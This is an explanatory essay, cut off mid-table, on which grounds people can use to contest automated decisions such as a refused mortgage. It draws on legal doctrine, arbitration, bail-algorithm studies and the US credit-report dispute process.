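# Contesting an AI decision's inputs, data and authority instead of its judgment

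## The parts of an automated decision and the grounds for contesting it

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan, keeps a welfare benefit or reaches a job interview. Many such systems now use machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases how to predict new ones, and the resulting method can be too complex for anyone to follow in full. Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong or improper so that someone reviews, corrects or revokes it.

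Challenges to automated decisions usually go to a reviewer, such as a complaints officer or a judge, who must be able to tell whether something went wrong. This is hard when the reviewer can't follow the system's reasoning. One proposal is to let people challenge only what a reviewer can still check: whether the data were right, whether the decision-maker applied its rules correctly and had the power to decide, whether it kept the system within its approved use, and whether it followed the required procedure. People could not challenge the conclusion the system draws from the facts. How useful the remaining grounds are depends on where the errors in a decision come from.

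### One loan refusal, step by step

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe Aisha, who applies for a mortgage to buy her first house. The bank's automated system refuses her because her debt-to-income ratio, the share of her income that goes to debt payments, is too high. Their example has no figures, so the ones that follow are invented.

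The bank starts from recorded facts, which come from Aisha, the bank's own databases, and outside sources such as public records and court judgments. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes this mix of sources for lending generally. Aisha's file shows an income of 6,000 dollars a month and debt payments of 2,400.

Software then turns the facts into features, the quantities that the model takes as input. Here it divides 2,400 by 6,000 to get a ratio of 40 percent. Other features can be much more speculative than this arithmetic. Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, gives the example of inferring from someone's search for deep-fryers that she eats deep-fried food and is therefore a health risk. Such statements are inferred data, which a system derives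 from other data and which may then serve as input to another decision.

The model uses Aisha's features to estimate the probability that she will repay, say 0.73. The bank lends only above 0.80, so it refuses her. The refusal therefore depends on the bank's threshold as well as the estimate. Bayamlıoğlu treats the step from score to consequence as a separate norm, which people can question by asking what score should be enough for a loan and why.

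Finally, someone acts on the result. The bank's mortgage department sends the letter, though a data broker may have supplied the file and an outside vendor may have built the model. Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that no human makes the final decision. If a loan officer decides with the model's advice, Aisha also has to find out what the officer did with it.

### Wrong about the world, or wrong given the facts

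Freiesleben and colleagues supply a notation for these steps. Aisha's true feature values are $x$, and the values on record are $\tilde{x}$. If she paid off a car loan of 600 dollars a month last year and nobody updated the file, her true ratio is 30 percent, while the recorded one is 40. The true probability that a person with features $x$ repays is $p(x)$. Nobody knows this number, so the bank uses $\hat{p}$, a model's estimate of it from past borrowers. The threshold is $\tau$, here 0.80. The outcome $y$ is 1 if Aisha would repay and 0 if she would not.

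With 1 meaning "lend" and 0 meaning "refuse", this gives three decisions to compare:

- the actual decision, $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})$, which is 1 if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$ and otherwise 0
- the decision that the true facts warrant, $d(x)$, which is 1 if $p(x) > \tau$ and otherwise 0
- the decision that matches what would really happen, $d^* = y$

A refusal is wrong about the world, or "normatively" incorrect in the paper's terms, if Aisha would have repaid, so that $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d^*$. It is wrong given the facts, or "epistemically" incorrect, if her true features put her above the threshold, so that $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d(x)$. Either error can occur without the other. For example, a bank may lend to a young applicant with a high salary and little debt, who then loses her job and defaults. Lending to her was right given the facts but wrong about the world, and by choosing a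 threshold the bank accepts some errors like this in advance. Both senses of "correct" are relative to the bank's own aims, which somebody may still think are bad.

In this notation, a refusal can go wrong in three ways. The record may be wrong ($\tilde{x}$ is not $x$), the model's estimate may be wrong ($\hat{p}$ is not $p$), or both may be right and Aisha would have repaid the bank despite the risk. A letter from the car lender can show that the loan on her record is outdated. No similar evidence can show that the estimate is wrong, because nobody can observe $p$, and once the bank has refused her the money, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it. The proposal follows this distinction fairly closely, allowing challenges to errors in the record but not to errors in the estimate.

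Some defects lie outside the formula. If the bank had no power to leave refusals to software, the refusal is improper even if the record and the model are perfect.

### The five checkable grounds and the judgment

The judgment, or substantive inference, is the step from the facts on record to a conclusion about the person. Checkable grounds are defects that a challenger can show without assessing that judgment.

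| | What it is | In Aisha's case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | A recorded fact about the person is false, outdated or about someone else | The file still lists the car loan that she paid off |
| Misapplied rule | The decision-maker departed from the law, policy or formula that it had to apply | The software counts her rent as debt, contrary to the bank's lending policy |
| Lack of authority | The person, body or system had no legal or delegated power to make this decision | A broker's software issues the refusal, but the bank has delegated refusals only to its own loan officers |
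| Use out of scope | The decision-maker used the system for purposes, people or conditions outside its approval | The bank approved the model for car loans and ran it on a mortgage |
| Faulty procedure | The decision-maker skipped a required step or did it wrongly | The bank missed the yearly recalibration that its own policy requires |
| Judgment (closed to challenge) | The inference from the recorded facts to a conclusion about the person | On correct facts the model puts her chance of repaying at 0.73, and she thinks that is too low |

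Huang and Grote offer three possible causes of Aisha's refusal: a clerical error, an incorrect formula for the ratio, and outdated data. The incorrect formula is a misapplied rule, and the other two are wrong data. A reviewer can establish any of them without judging whether Aisha is a good risk.

A person can contest a decision for misapplying the rules even when the software's arithmetic is correct. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on government AI, gives the example of a disability benefit for which the legal standard is "medical necessity". The factors in the software should not be treated as the only way to show medical necessity. An agency that treats them that way has replaced the legal test with a narrower one, and a reviewer can detect this by comparing the statute with the software's specification.

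Some complaints don't fit the scheme well. If an employee entered a threshold of 0.85 when the bank's policy sets it at 0.80, that is a misapplied rule. But if Aisha complains that 0.80 is too cautious, she is disputing the policy itself, which none of the five grounds covers. Inferred data are also hard to classify, because an entry such as "unstable employment" looks like a fact in the file but is a conclusion about the person.

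### Contestation and recourse

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time, on the assumption that the present one is correct. If the bank tells Aisha that it would have approved her with a ratio under 36 percent, she can pay down her debts and reapply. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which concerns a future decision, from contestation, which concerns a past one. Recourse also presupposes that she trusts the bank's answer and cooperates with the bank, whereas someone who contests a decision suspects an error. The bank may prefer that she not find one, since it could be held liable.

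Aisha's true ratio is 30 percent, so if the bank tells her that she needed a ratio under 36 percent, she can calculate her own and notice that the bank has a wrong figure. The explanation is useless to her as advice because her ratio is already below the limit, but it is very good evidence of the error. However, many different changes would turn a refusal into an approval, and the bank might have told her about her years in her job instead. Huang and Grote therefore think it easier and more reliable for the bank to confirm its record with her directly and then run the application again.

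Both ideas have narrower and wider versions in the literature. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, report that other researchers reserve the word "appeal" for decisions based on faulty or incomplete data. They consider contestability broader than recourse and appeal combined, because it also requires a channel for objecting and a process of review. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, take a still wider view, in which people may want to contest a system's goals, its sources of data, or the use of automation at all. A closed list of five grounds would exclude most of these objections, unless they also involved a breach of authority or scope.

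### Evidence that starts a review and evidence that ends it

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" as shorthand for remedies including review, correction and a rerun. They distinguish a triggering standard of evidence, which is met by showing a serious possibility of error and leads to a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. Their account needs only the triggering standard.

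The car lender's letter would get Aisha a review, but not yet a mortgage. Reversal for wrong data normally depends on whether the error was material, meaning that correcting it would change the decision. The natural test is to run the same system again on the corrected data. If a ratio of 30 percent raises the estimate to 0.86, she gets the loan, but if it raises the estimate only to 0.78, the bank corrects its file and she still gets no mortgage. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, assuming the model itself is right, a changed answer shows the original decision to be wrong given the facts. Lack of authority does not obviously depend on a re-run, since a body without the power to refuse her lacks that power whatever the model's answer.

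Researchers disagree about who should have to produce the evidence. Huang and Grote leave it to the person to detect the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) would require the operator to show that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. This difference matters in practice because Aisha cannot see most of the information the bank holds on her.

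Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, uses "explanation without evidence" to describe the position of a refused applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio was too high but cannot check the figure. Stewart lists four other ways contestation fails. A person may get no reason at all, have evidence but no forum, reach a forum with no standards for success, or win and see no correction. Stewart also coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those with a result, challengers with at least partial access to evidence got a favourable outcome in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for challengers without access.

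Those numbers probably overstate the effect of access. Stewart attributes the gap largely to selection effects, and the coding may have widened it. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could state a specific, testable claim and no access if they could not, which would tend to move better-prepared cases into the successful group. Even so, it is hard to see how Aisha could argue that the data was wrong without seeing it.

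### Where the idea comes from

Most of the five grounds predate computers. In US constitutional law, due process requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away certain important interests. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this requires a state to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments.

Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argued that automation was weakening these protections. Notices did not adequately explain the computer's decision, and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. Programmers were also changing rules as they translated them into code, without any delegated authority to make policy. For example, US food stamp law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of benefits but allowed six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. A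 programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. Citron's criticisms cover misapplied rules, lack of authority and faulty procedure, but she did not propose limiting people to such grounds. She also wanted quality control of the systems themselves.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, and sorted possible designs along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarizes the scheme, a contestation rule sets details such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, while a contestation standard only declares a right to contest and leaves the details to later decision-makers. The second axis separates procedural contestation, which provides a process without necessarily tying it to particular rights,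 from substantive contestation, which also specifies the grounds of challenge.

Crossing the axes gives four models:

- a procedural rule: a detailed process with no specified grounds
- a substantive rule: a detailed process with specified grounds
- a procedural standard: a bare right to contest
- a substantive standard: specified grounds, with the process left open

The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes close to the bare right to contest. Its Article 22(3) lets people contest certain fully automated decisions but, as Lyons and colleagues note, does not specify how the review should work. The proposal to limit contestation is substantive because it specifies grounds, and it could be either a rule or a standard. It also closes the list of grounds, which Kaminski and Urban's scheme does not require.

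### The proposal at its strongest

Suppose the bank's model predicts repayment better than any loan officer, and no reviewer can understand how. A reviewer who overruled the 0.73 would be acting on a hunch. But the reviewer can still check the car loan, the treatment of rent, the delegation of powers, the model's approval and the recalibration log, and can give reasons that both Aisha and the bank can verify. These checks don't require examining the model's internals, so they work the same way for a simple scorecard as for a system far beyond human understanding. They also hold the bank to the law and to its existing commitments. On this view, a narrow right serves Aisha better than a broad one because reviewers can enforce only the narrow one.

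If the car loan is still running, the bank has followed every rule, and the estimate is still 0.73 but wrong about her, she has no ground of challenge under the proposal. This is true even if equally accurate models would have approved her (predictive multiplicity) or she can point to facts the system never considered that would change the decision (overruling evidence). The proposal's value depends on how many people are in that position, and on whether anything can be added for them that does not require a reviewer to follow the model's reasoning.

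## The argument for leaving the judgment alone

The case for limiting people like Aisha to checkable grounds rests on four premises:

1. Reviewers cannot reliably assess reasoning that is better than their own.
2. They can still verify the data, the rules, the decision-maker's authority and the procedure.
3. Defects of those kinds are common and harmful.
4. If weaker reviewers replace the system's judgment with their own, decisions get worse.

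Premises 1 and 4 are the reasons for barring challenges to the judgment. Without the other two, the argument would support denying Aisha any right of challenge.

### Whether reviewers can assess reasoning better than their own

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on 3,957 questions from the kind of work people do when they oversee AI, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was scored as the group's answer. The groups were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet model.

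Other groups had help from the model, which offered up to three candidate answers with reasons. On questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7 percent of the time and aided groups only 20.6 percent. On questions Sonnet got right, the aided groups did 7.3 points better. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. The pattern is still worrying for appeals, because a reviewer usually starts with the system's decision and explanation, which is closer to the position of the aided groups.

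Errors may become harder to catch as AI systems improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, points out that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so checking can become more expensive as errors become rarer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Complaints are a partial exception because they come from people who think they have been wronged, so errors should be more common among their cases than among all decisions.

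A weaker judge can sometimes check a stronger one. A mediocre mathematician can verify a proof that only a great one could have found, because each step can be tested separately. An estimate that Aisha has a 73 percent chance of repaying has no steps to test. So the premise seems roughly right for predictions about people, provided it is read as "cannot reliably" and not as "cannot". Even the unaided groups in the study, who were slightly less accurate than the model, were right on more than a third of the questions it got wrong.

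### What reviewers can still verify

The English case *R (Gopikrishna) v Office of the Independent Adjudicator* (2015) shows that an error in the record can be proved without assessing a student's academic ability. A university ended a student's course because it doubted that she could complete it. She appealed within the university and then complained to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales. The OIA rejected her complaint, believing that the appeal panel had considered a supportive letter from her tutor. Emails later proved that the student had sent the letter the morning after the hearing and that an administrator had rejected it as too late.

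The judge in that case drew on the Court of Appeal's test for mistakes of fact, from *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). The test requires a mistake about an existing fact, which can include whether certain evidence was available. The true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable, and the person complaining must not be responsible for the mistake. The mistake must also have played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning, which is an easier condition to meet than the re-run test.

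However, a checkable error may go unnoticed for a long time. The university had wrongly told the OIA that the panel had seen the letter, and the parties recognised the mistake only during the court hearing, three years after the panel met. To catch such an error, somebody must have access to the evidence, as Stewart's study of contestation failures also suggests, and must think to check it.

A single defect of this kind can cause serious harm. In *Hafez v. Equifax* (2021), a US borrower complained that a loan servicer had misreported the status of her student loans. *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), a comparative legal study with contributors on nine other legal systems, reports that her credit score fell by 97 points and she was refused housing. The court dismissed her case, partly because she had not sufficiently alleged an inaccuracy in her credit reports.

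Data errors will probably also matter more over time, because a better model does not by itself correct bad records, such as one showing that Aisha still owes money on her car. Suppose, with invented figures, that bad records cause wrong decisions in 3 percent of cases and bad judgment does so in another 10 percent. Records then account for 23 percent of the errors. If a better model cuts the judgment errors to 2 percent of cases and nobody improves the records, that share rises to 60 percent.

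### What happens when a weaker reviewer decides

Suppose that a system is right in 95 percent of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer in 80 percent, where "right" means the answer that the true facts warrant. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the cases that one gets wrong are no harder than average for the other. They disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong:

- The system alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of cases.
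- The reviewer alone is right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 of cases.

The system and the reviewer therefore disagree in 23 percent of cases, and the system is right in about 83 percent of those (0.19 / 0.23). If the reviewer always prevailed, the reviewer would correct 4 errors and introduce 19 in every hundred decisions, and accuracy would fall from 95 to 80 percent.

Errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Let $c$ be the share of cases that both get wrong, which is 0.01 under independence. The system's share of the disagreements is then

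$$\frac{0.20 - c}{0.25 - 2c}$$

The share of disagreements in which the system is right rises with $c$. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both make exactly the same errors. If that figure applied here, $c$ would be about 0.046 and the share would be 97 percent. Correlated errors strengthen the case for leaving the judgment alone because when the system is wrong, the reviewer is usually wrong too.

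Evidence the system lacked has the opposite effect. A system that is right in 95 percent of all cases may do much worse in the few where its record is missing a decisive fact. If it were right in only 60 percent of those cases, and a reviewer who had the missing fact were right in 90 percent, the reviewer would be right in 86 percent of their disagreements, assuming independent errors. If such cases made up 5 percent of the total and the reviewer decided only those, overall accuracy would rise from 95 to 96.5 percent.

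| | Only the system is right | Only the reviewer is right | System's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80%, independent errors | 19% | 4% | 83% |
| 95% and 80%, errors correlated at 0.41 | 15.4% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 60% and 90%, reviewer has a decisive extra fact | 6% | 36% | 14% |

Another weakness of the 83 percent figure is that it covers all disagreements, whereas people seldom challenge decisions in their favour. If 1,000 people claim a benefit and 900 are entitled to it, a system that is 95 percent accurate for both groups wrongly refuses 45 of the entitled and rightly refuses 95 of the others. If all 140 appeal, an independent reviewer with 80 percent accuracy sides with 36 of the 45 and 19 of the 95. The reviewer is right in 36 of these 55 reversals, or 65 percent, despite being much less accurate than the system. Most of the reviewer's mistakes would have been refusals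 of people whom the system approved and who therefore don't appeal.

This depends on how many claimants are entitled. If only half were, the reviewer would be right in 17 percent of reversals. In general, a reviewer with 80 percent accuracy and independent errors improves decisions overall if more than one in five of the challenged refusals is wrong. We can't determine whether that condition holds from a system's overall accuracy. The premise that weaker reviewers make decisions worse is therefore true in many settings but can't be assumed in all.

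Ideally the reviewer would decide only the cases that the system gets wrong. On the questions that Shi and colleagues used, a reviewer who chose the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided group had it would have been 78.0 percent accurate, nearly 13 points better than Sonnet alone. They tried to reach that accuracy by choosing between the human and model answers according to how confident each source was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone. Huang and Grote suggest that information about a model's uncertainty could help someone argue for overturning its decision. It may help, but current confidence measures seem too crude for a reviewer to know from them when to take over.

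### Evidence from bail decisions

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used real pretrial decisions from a large mid-Atlantic US city to test the effect of human overrides. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial and recommended release or detention. Judges made the final decision. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

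As with a refused loan, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because defendants came before judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes and compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Matching the rates kept a judge from looking worse just for being more lenient.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by overriding at random. But the remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They used the information that the algorithm had much as their colleagues did, which suggests that their advantage came from information it lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental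 health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

The finding about skilled judges is less secure than the average result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. But useful extra information may be fairly common. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a trial at Georgia State University in which roughly two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. Telling useful information apart from noise appears to be the harder skill.

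Bail judges also have a different job from complaint reviewers. They can override any recommendation on their own initiative, while a reviewer hears from someone who has a reason to object and may bring new evidence. The study is therefore a good argument against unrestricted overrides, but a weaker one against letting Aisha show that the model missed something. The arithmetic doesn't rule out every remedy for bad judgment either. It is an argument against replacing the model's answer with the reviewer's, but a successful challenge could instead send the case back for a new decision.

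### Judicial review and appeals

Courts already separate how an official reached a decision from whether it was right. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that judicial review in England and Wales is a challenge to how a public body made its decision, and that the court will not substitute the decision it thinks is correct. A public body that loses can often make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. Someone who wants to argue that the decision was wrong needs an appeal on the merits, if the law provides one.

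Even some appeals leave the judgment largely alone. In *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had lived in territory held by the Islamic State group in Syria. The Home Secretary had assessed her as a risk to national security and stripped her of her citizenship. She appealed to a specialist commission, which can make its own findings of fact and hear evidence the Home Secretary never saw. The Supreme Court held that the commission should still not replace the Home Secretary's assessment of the risk with its own.

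The court had two reasons for leaving the minister's assessment of the risk alone. First, assessing a risk means evaluating possibilities, which nobody can prove or disprove like a past event. Second, Parliament gave the decision to the minister, who has expert advice and is accountable to Parliament for it. These reasons also apply to some questions of fact. If the commission thought that the woman had probably never been in Syria, the minister's decision could still stand, because a substantial possibility that she had been there might be enough to justify it. But if there was no real possibility that she had been there, and her presence was critical to the decision, the commission would have to allow the appeal.

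This is superficially very close to the proposal for AI, but one difference is that the commission also asks whether the evidence as a whole gives the decision a rational basis. The UK Supreme Court lists irrationality alongside legal error, procedural unfairness and ignorance of an established fact as grounds for quashing a decision. An irrationality test is very deferential, but it applies to the judgment itself, and none of the five checkable grounds does. A model that refused every applicant born on a Tuesday might pass a check of its data, rules, authority, scope and procedure, but a court could still find the result irrational.

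Ministers also answer for their judgments outside court, in Parliament. A minister who relies on an AI system remains accountable there in principle, but Parliament would probably learn little by questioning someone who cannot explain the system's assessment. Aisha's bank has no such forum, and the nearest equivalent is perhaps a regulator.

### Academic judgment

Under the Higher Education Act 2004, students cannot use the OIA's complaints scheme to dispute academic judgment. The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines academic judgment as a judgment on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, such as a mark or a degree class. The OIA can still examine the facts, whether the university followed fair procedures, how it treated the evidence, and whether there are signs of bias.

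Courts show similar restraint on the ground that they lack the competence to make such judgments. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the Court of Appeal said that a court's view of what mark a student deserved would be "jejune and inappropriate". But according to *Gopikrishna*, judges have kept some exceptions, including actual bias and deliberately using marking to disadvantage a particular student.

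In a case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic and that a detection tool had identified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The OIA could consider whether it was reasonable for the university to believe the marker's account over the tool's result, and decided that it was. It could not assess the quality of the feedback, but it noted that two people had marked the dissertation and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

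Those other academics are the safeguard on an unreviewed mark. A bank could use a second model as its second marker, but this would probably be a weaker check. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, compared with 0.41 between people and models. Moreover, the legal immunity protects an expert's opinion, and a mark produced by software alone might not contain one. The London School of Economics' marking policy (LSE, 2025) avoids this problem by allowing AI to assist but not replace human academic judgment in determining marks.

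England also tried something very like the proposal with a statistical system in 2020, when the pandemic stopped school exams and exam boards calculated grades by statistically adjusting schools' estimates. Ofqual, the exams regulator, set out the grounds of appeal in *Background information for appeals for GCSE, AS, A level* (2020). A school could appeal if the board had used the wrong data or failed to apply its procedures properly. Students could not appeal on the ground that they disagreed with the school's judgment of the grade they would have achieved, but they could report bias or malpractice.

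The Higher Education Policy Institute's *A-Levels 2020* criticised the original appeals as "narrow, technical appeals against the process, not the outcome". An unfair grade could stand because the exam board had correctly followed its own flawed rules. Students eventually received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one. This helped students with accurate data, whom the original grounds of appeal could not have helped.

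### Arbitration and the business judgment rule

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept the decision, or award, of a private arbitrator. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award because of corruption or fraud, or because an arbitrator was evidently partial, committed serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, or exceeded their powers. It cannot do so just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that parties relying on the Act cannot add to these grounds by contract. The Court reasoned that awards should be final, and that fuller review would turn arbitration into a prelude to a long court case. English law does allow certain appeals on points of law unless the parties have excluded them.

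Finality is a reason to limit review even when the reviewer is as capable as the arbitrator, so the argument from finality does not depend on AI being superhuman. But the argument is much easier to accept when both sides have consented. Commercial parties usually have a say in who the arbitrator is, and an arbitrator who wants more work needs a reputation for fairness with both sides. Aisha has no say in which model the bank uses, and the model's vendor needs a good reputation only with banks. She is more like a consumer who finds an arbitration clause in a standard contract, where critics of arbitration think consent is weakest. If an arbitrator leaves the decision to AI, the natural ground for a party to challenge it is also that the arbitrator exceeded their powers.

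The US business judgment rule protects company directors in a similar way. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, the court will not second-guess the decision, however badly it turned out. But in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a meeting of about two hours, without properly informing themselves of its value. The court faulted their preparation and did not have to decide what the right price was.

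In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court gave these reasons for the business judgment rule: shareholders voluntarily accept the risk of bad business judgment, litigation years later is a poor way to evaluate a business decision, and fear of liability would make directors too cautious. Shareholders can also vote directors out or sell their shares, and a badly run company may become a takeover target. Directors with a conflict of interest lose the rule's protection and may have to prove that the deal was fair.

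Competition gives the bank some comparable discipline, because the bank loses money on bad loans and forgoes profit when it refuses good ones. But it sees only the losses on bad loans. Aisha can try another lender, which is a real safeguard if that lender judges differently, but it may have bought the same model. A person who applies for a state benefit usually cannot apply elsewhere.

These institutions support the claim that limited review can be reasonable, but they do not establish that it is enough, because each relies on other checks that an AI system would have only in part. The analogy is strongest where the operator has recreated those checks, for instance by commissioning independent assessments or paying compensation for errors.

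### Courts that decide the merits themselves

Austrian administrative law takes the opposite approach. *Case 1* imagines a restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, who applies online for a 5,000-euro pandemic bonus. The platform tells her that she is not eligible, gives no reason, and blocks her from applying again. Zußner, who covers Austria in the paper, explains that the Austrian courts would probably treat the block as a formal refusal. An administrative court must then examine the reasons, investigate further if necessary, and decide on its own findings of fact whether she should have received the bonus. The court has the same duties whether the platform uses a simple program or machine learning, and ordinary legislation cannot remove the constitutional right of appeal.

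The argument from accuracy has less force here because it assumes that the system and the reviewer measure the same thing, one more accurately than the other. The court has to decide whether Mrs Ratatouille meets the legal conditions for a bonus, and it has the authority to settle that question. A model's prediction that people like her are usually ineligible is at most evidence. The court can make mistakes about her accounts, but it isn't predicting anything, and it can read all the relevant documents and rules. Much of what the Austrian court does would therefore count as checking for wrong data or misapplied rules. The real conflict arises when the law itself requires a forecast, such as whether someone is dangerous.

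Keller (2022), in *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making*, defends wide contestation on grounds that don't depend on accuracy. On this view, the rule of law entitles people to be heard by an impartial tribunal, to present evidence and legal arguments, and to receive a reasoned explanation. The law should treat them as intelligent participants, and democracies should be wary of closing off legitimate ways to challenge decisions. A narrow right can preserve the hearing and much of the evidence, but it cannot let Aisha argue that the conclusion about her is wrong, which may be what she most wants to say. Someone who shares Keller's view could accept every number in the 95 and 80 percent example and still think a somewhat less accurate process is worth having. How much accuracy to give up is a question of values, and the answer presumably differs between a loan and a prison sentence.

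A challenger can lose even under full review. According to the German contribution to *Case 1*, a German court would find the unexplained refusal formally defective but would still uphold it if Mrs Ratatouille was ineligible. If she was eligible, the court would grant the bonus directly. The German legislature has also limited the problem by permitting fully automated administrative decisions only where officials have no discretion or margin of judgment.

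It is less clear how courts would fully review a machine-learning system. Italy's highest administrative court has held that judges must be able to examine an algorithm's construction, its data and the reasonableness of its rule. But Stefano D'Ancona, who covers Italy in the same study, writes that the courts seem to have worked this out only for rule-based programs. The Dutch contributors report that their country's standard also comes from rule-based cases, but they don't expect very different rules for machine learning. D'Ancona is more doubtful, and regards the inability to trace a model's whole path to its answer as an unsolved problem, more technological than legal.

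## Wrong data: the right to dispute a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people in the US dispute entries in their credit reports, such as Aisha's paid-off car loan. The companies that compile the reports now process millions of disputes a year. Credit reports are about the most favourable test of a right to contest wrong data, because nobody needs expertise to see that a debt is paid or belongs to someone else.

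### From a refusal to a correction

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most American adults and sell reports to lenders, landlords, insurers and employers. Their data come from furnishers: banks, debt collectors and other firms that report on their customers. More than 30,000 furnishers were sending about 4 billion updates a month, according to the 2006 *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, and the Federal Reserve Board, part of the US central bank.

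Suppose Aisha's bank got its information about her car loan from one of these reports. The deadlines below come from the dispute section of the U.S. Code, and the numeric codes come from e-OSCAR, a messaging system that the credit bureaus jointly own.

1. The bank must notify Aisha that it refused her at least partly because of a credit report. Under the U.S. Code, it must also disclose a numerical credit score.
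2. She asks the credit bureau for her file, which the U.S. Code makes free for 60 days after the notice.
3. She tells the credit bureau that she has paid off the car loan and attaches the lender's letter. The credit bureau has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information in the meantime.
4. Within five business days, the credit bureau must notify the car lender and pass on all the relevant information she sent. In practice it sends a form with one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute.
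5. The car lender must investigate. It replies with a two-digit code, which means that the entry is accurate or that the credit bureau should change or delete it.
6. If the entry is inaccurate or incomplete, or if the credit bureau cannot verify it, the credit bureau must correct or delete it. Otherwise the entry stays, and Aisha can add a statement of her side. The credit bureau may limit her to 100 words if it helps her write them.

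The 1970 Act required only an investigation "within a reasonable period of time". Congress set the 30-day limit in 1996, and in 2003 it added that the investigation itself must be reasonable.

The information Aisha needs is spread across three companies. The bank knows why it refused her, the credit bureau holds the file, and the car lender knows whether she paid. The U.S. Code (2010) requires the bank to notify her that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot give her the reasons for it.

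The procedure also corrects the file without reversing the refusal. If the credit bureau deletes the car loan, Aisha can have it notify any lender that received her report in the past six months, or any employer that received it in the past two years. But the dispute section doesn't require the bank to reconsider her application. The 100-word statement is even weaker. A loan officer might read it, but it probably wouldn't affect an automated score.

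### How often the data are wrong

The best-known measurement of errors in credit reports is an FTC study that Congress ordered in 2003 and the agency published in February 2013. Mithal, an FTC official, described its design to a Senate subcommittee that year. Researchers selected consumers at random, and 1,001 of them reviewed their credit reports with a trained study associate. They reviewed 2,968 reports in total, usually one from each credit bureau per person. The researchers encouraged anyone who found a potential error that could affect their credit standing to dispute it through the ordinary legal process. They then obtained new reports and compared the scores before and after.

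| Outcome | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially material error and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in their credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit risk tier | about 50 | 5% |

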